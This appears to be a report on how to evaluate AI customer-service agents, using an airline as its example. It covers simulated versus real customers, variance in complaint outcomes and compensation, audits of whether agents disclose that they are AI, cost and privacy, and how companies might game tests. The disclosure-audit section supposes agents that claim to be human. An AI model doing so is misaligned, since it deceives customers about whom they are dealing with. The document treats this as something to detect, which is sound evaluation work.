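A test with thousands of conversations requires simulated customers, who are easier to serve than people. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, which was also polite three times as often as people were. Simulators also tended to give every detail at once. Prompting one simulator to behave more like the people in the study lowered its overall score for resembling them from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

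Scores also depend on which model simulates the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, the same agent scored 67.0% with one model as the customer and 75.9% with another. Ng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the complaining customer and found the results broadly consistent. The two best agents kept their places, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from fifth to third out of seven, swapping places with Qwen3-32B.

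Simulated customers can underestimate an agent's success with real people as well as overestimate it. *Lost in Simulation* included tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated attempts, and the agent succeeded on 30.8% of these with real people. Part of this difference is probably regression to the mean, because some tasks chosen for five failures will be ones the agent failed through bad luck.

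Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every type of request and level of difficulty. This suits the airline, which could check each new version with simulators and test with people only for the results it publishes.

Ng and colleagues also measured how much complaint handling varied between runs, by giving three agents the same 100 complaints five times. The average fairness score had a standard deviation between runs of only 0.04 to 0.06 on a five-point scale. They conclude that the benchmark's overall results are reliable, which seems right, but individual customers could still get less consistent treatment than the averages suggest. If the cases vary independently, the average of 100 varies only a tenth as much as a typical case, so the standard deviation for a typical case would be 0.4 to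 0.6 points.

The same reasoning applies to goodwill payments, the compensation the agent may offer at its discretion. The average offer was between $44 and $65 and moved by $2 to $5 between runs, which implies that the offer in a typical case moved by $21 to $48. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but a customer with the same complaint could plausibly get $30 on one attempt and $70 on the next.

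### Auditing disclosure

Measuring whether customers know they are talking to an AI requires a separate test. Independent callers would contact the airline by phone, chat and email at random times, with ordinary requests. They would record whether the agent says it is an AI, in what words, and whether it does so before the first question. Later in the conversation, they would ask "Am I speaking to a real person?" Some would ask this indirectly, and several callers would use each version, because answers in *RealityTest* varied with the wording and between attempts.

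Finally, each caller asks for a human and times the wait until someone who can deal with the request answers. Callers record an appointment for the next day separately from a connection. The airline should publish the median wait and the wait that one caller in ten exceeds, because an average can hide a few callers who never get through.

If all 60 test calls to one company include a notice, the rate of missing notices could still plausibly be as high as 5%, by the 3/n rule (3/60). For an estimate across companies, calling many companies is better than calling a few repeatedly, because a company usually writes its notice once and a tenth call to it adds little information. If 20% of 200 companies give no notice, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way. To find the share of customers affected, the auditor would have to weight companies by their number of customer contacts.

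If an agent claims to be human, the callers often can't tell whether that is true, so the auditor needs the company's log of which calls the AI handled. Without the log, the audit can count only the agents that admit to being AI at some point, which gives a minimum count of AI agents.

Test callers know what they are listening for, so they can't show what ordinary customers believe. To find that out, the auditor surveys customers within a day of an ordinary contact, without warning them about the study beforehand. The first question is "Who dealt with your request?", and the options are a person, an automated system or not sure. The auditor asks only afterwards whether they remember being told about an AI. Customers served by staff get the same questions, which shows how often people mistake a human for an AI. At the end, the auditor tells all the customers whether a person or an AI handled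 their request.

Matching the answers to the logs gives the share of customers who are unaware they talked to an AI, without guessing at the separate rates in the earlier formula. The main weakness is that some customers won't reply. If 40% of the AI's customers reply and 22% of those say they talked to a person, the share among all its customers could be anywhere from 9% to 69%, depending on what the rest believed. A short question at the end of the call would probably get more answers than an email.

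### Who could run the tests, and what companies would publish

Regulators are best placed to run the disclosure audit because they can demand the logs. Consumer groups could place the test calls but would need companies' cooperation for the rest. The airline could pay an outside auditor to test reliability, provided the auditor selects the requests and has the right to publish the results.

NIST already runs programmes that include some of what such a test would need. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes one from July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see and lets outside experts contribute that data. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes another that includes field tests with human users. Both would need adapting to test a company's whole agent with the company's own policy.

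To let outsiders judge the result, a company would have to publish at least:

- the version tested, the date, and every later change of model or policy
- how the tester drew and weighted the requests
- success by type of request and group of customers, on one attempt and on all five
- severe errors, with the number of conversations and the upper limit
- the results of staff on the same requests, and how many problems stayed solved
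- how often the agent disclosed that it was an AI, unprompted and when asked, and the wait for a person

Negi and colleagues propose a minimum standard for reports on voice agents, covering timing, recovery from disruption and outcomes verified from records. None of the 13 published reports they checked complied with it.

### Cost, privacy and gaming

Running 3,000 conversations with an AI is fairly cheap, but paying people to read them all would be expensive. The people in Singh and colleagues' study took 24 to 36 minutes per conversation, so one person would need about nine months of full-time work to read 3,000. Instead, software can check all 3,000 for errors that leave a record, such as a wrong refund, and people can read a random sample and whatever the software flags. This would give a weaker guarantee about errors that exist only in words, such as Air Canada's advice on bereavement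 fares, because people would not read every conversation.

A small shop can't afford even this. Its vendor could run the large test on the parts that all the vendor's clients share, but the shop would still need a short test of its own policy and tools. If 100 requests produced no severe errors, the shop could at least rule out a rate above 3%. Spreading a test across varied tasks also helps to keep costs down. Hardy and colleagues calculated that about 14 tasks from each of nine benchmarks could have ranked models usefully for $8,144, while running the full set cost more than $47,000.

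Real requests contain personal details, so companies may object to their use for privacy reasons. The tester can replace names, dates and booking numbers with invented ones and build matching records in the test database. Ng and colleagues did something similar with complaints from X, though they also rewrote the cases to make them more coherent. An airline's tester should keep the customer's confusing wording, because the agent has to handle that too.

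It is harder to stop a company from gaming the test. The company could tune its agent to last year's requests, or recognise the auditor's calls and send them to its best staff. The auditor can guard against tuning by keeping the requests secret, and can make its calls hard to spot by using ordinary phone numbers and real bookings. It can also compare the test results with live service. If the agent succeeds on 95% of the test's booking changes but a third of real customers with the same request contact the airline again within a week, the auditor has good reason to look at the live conversations.
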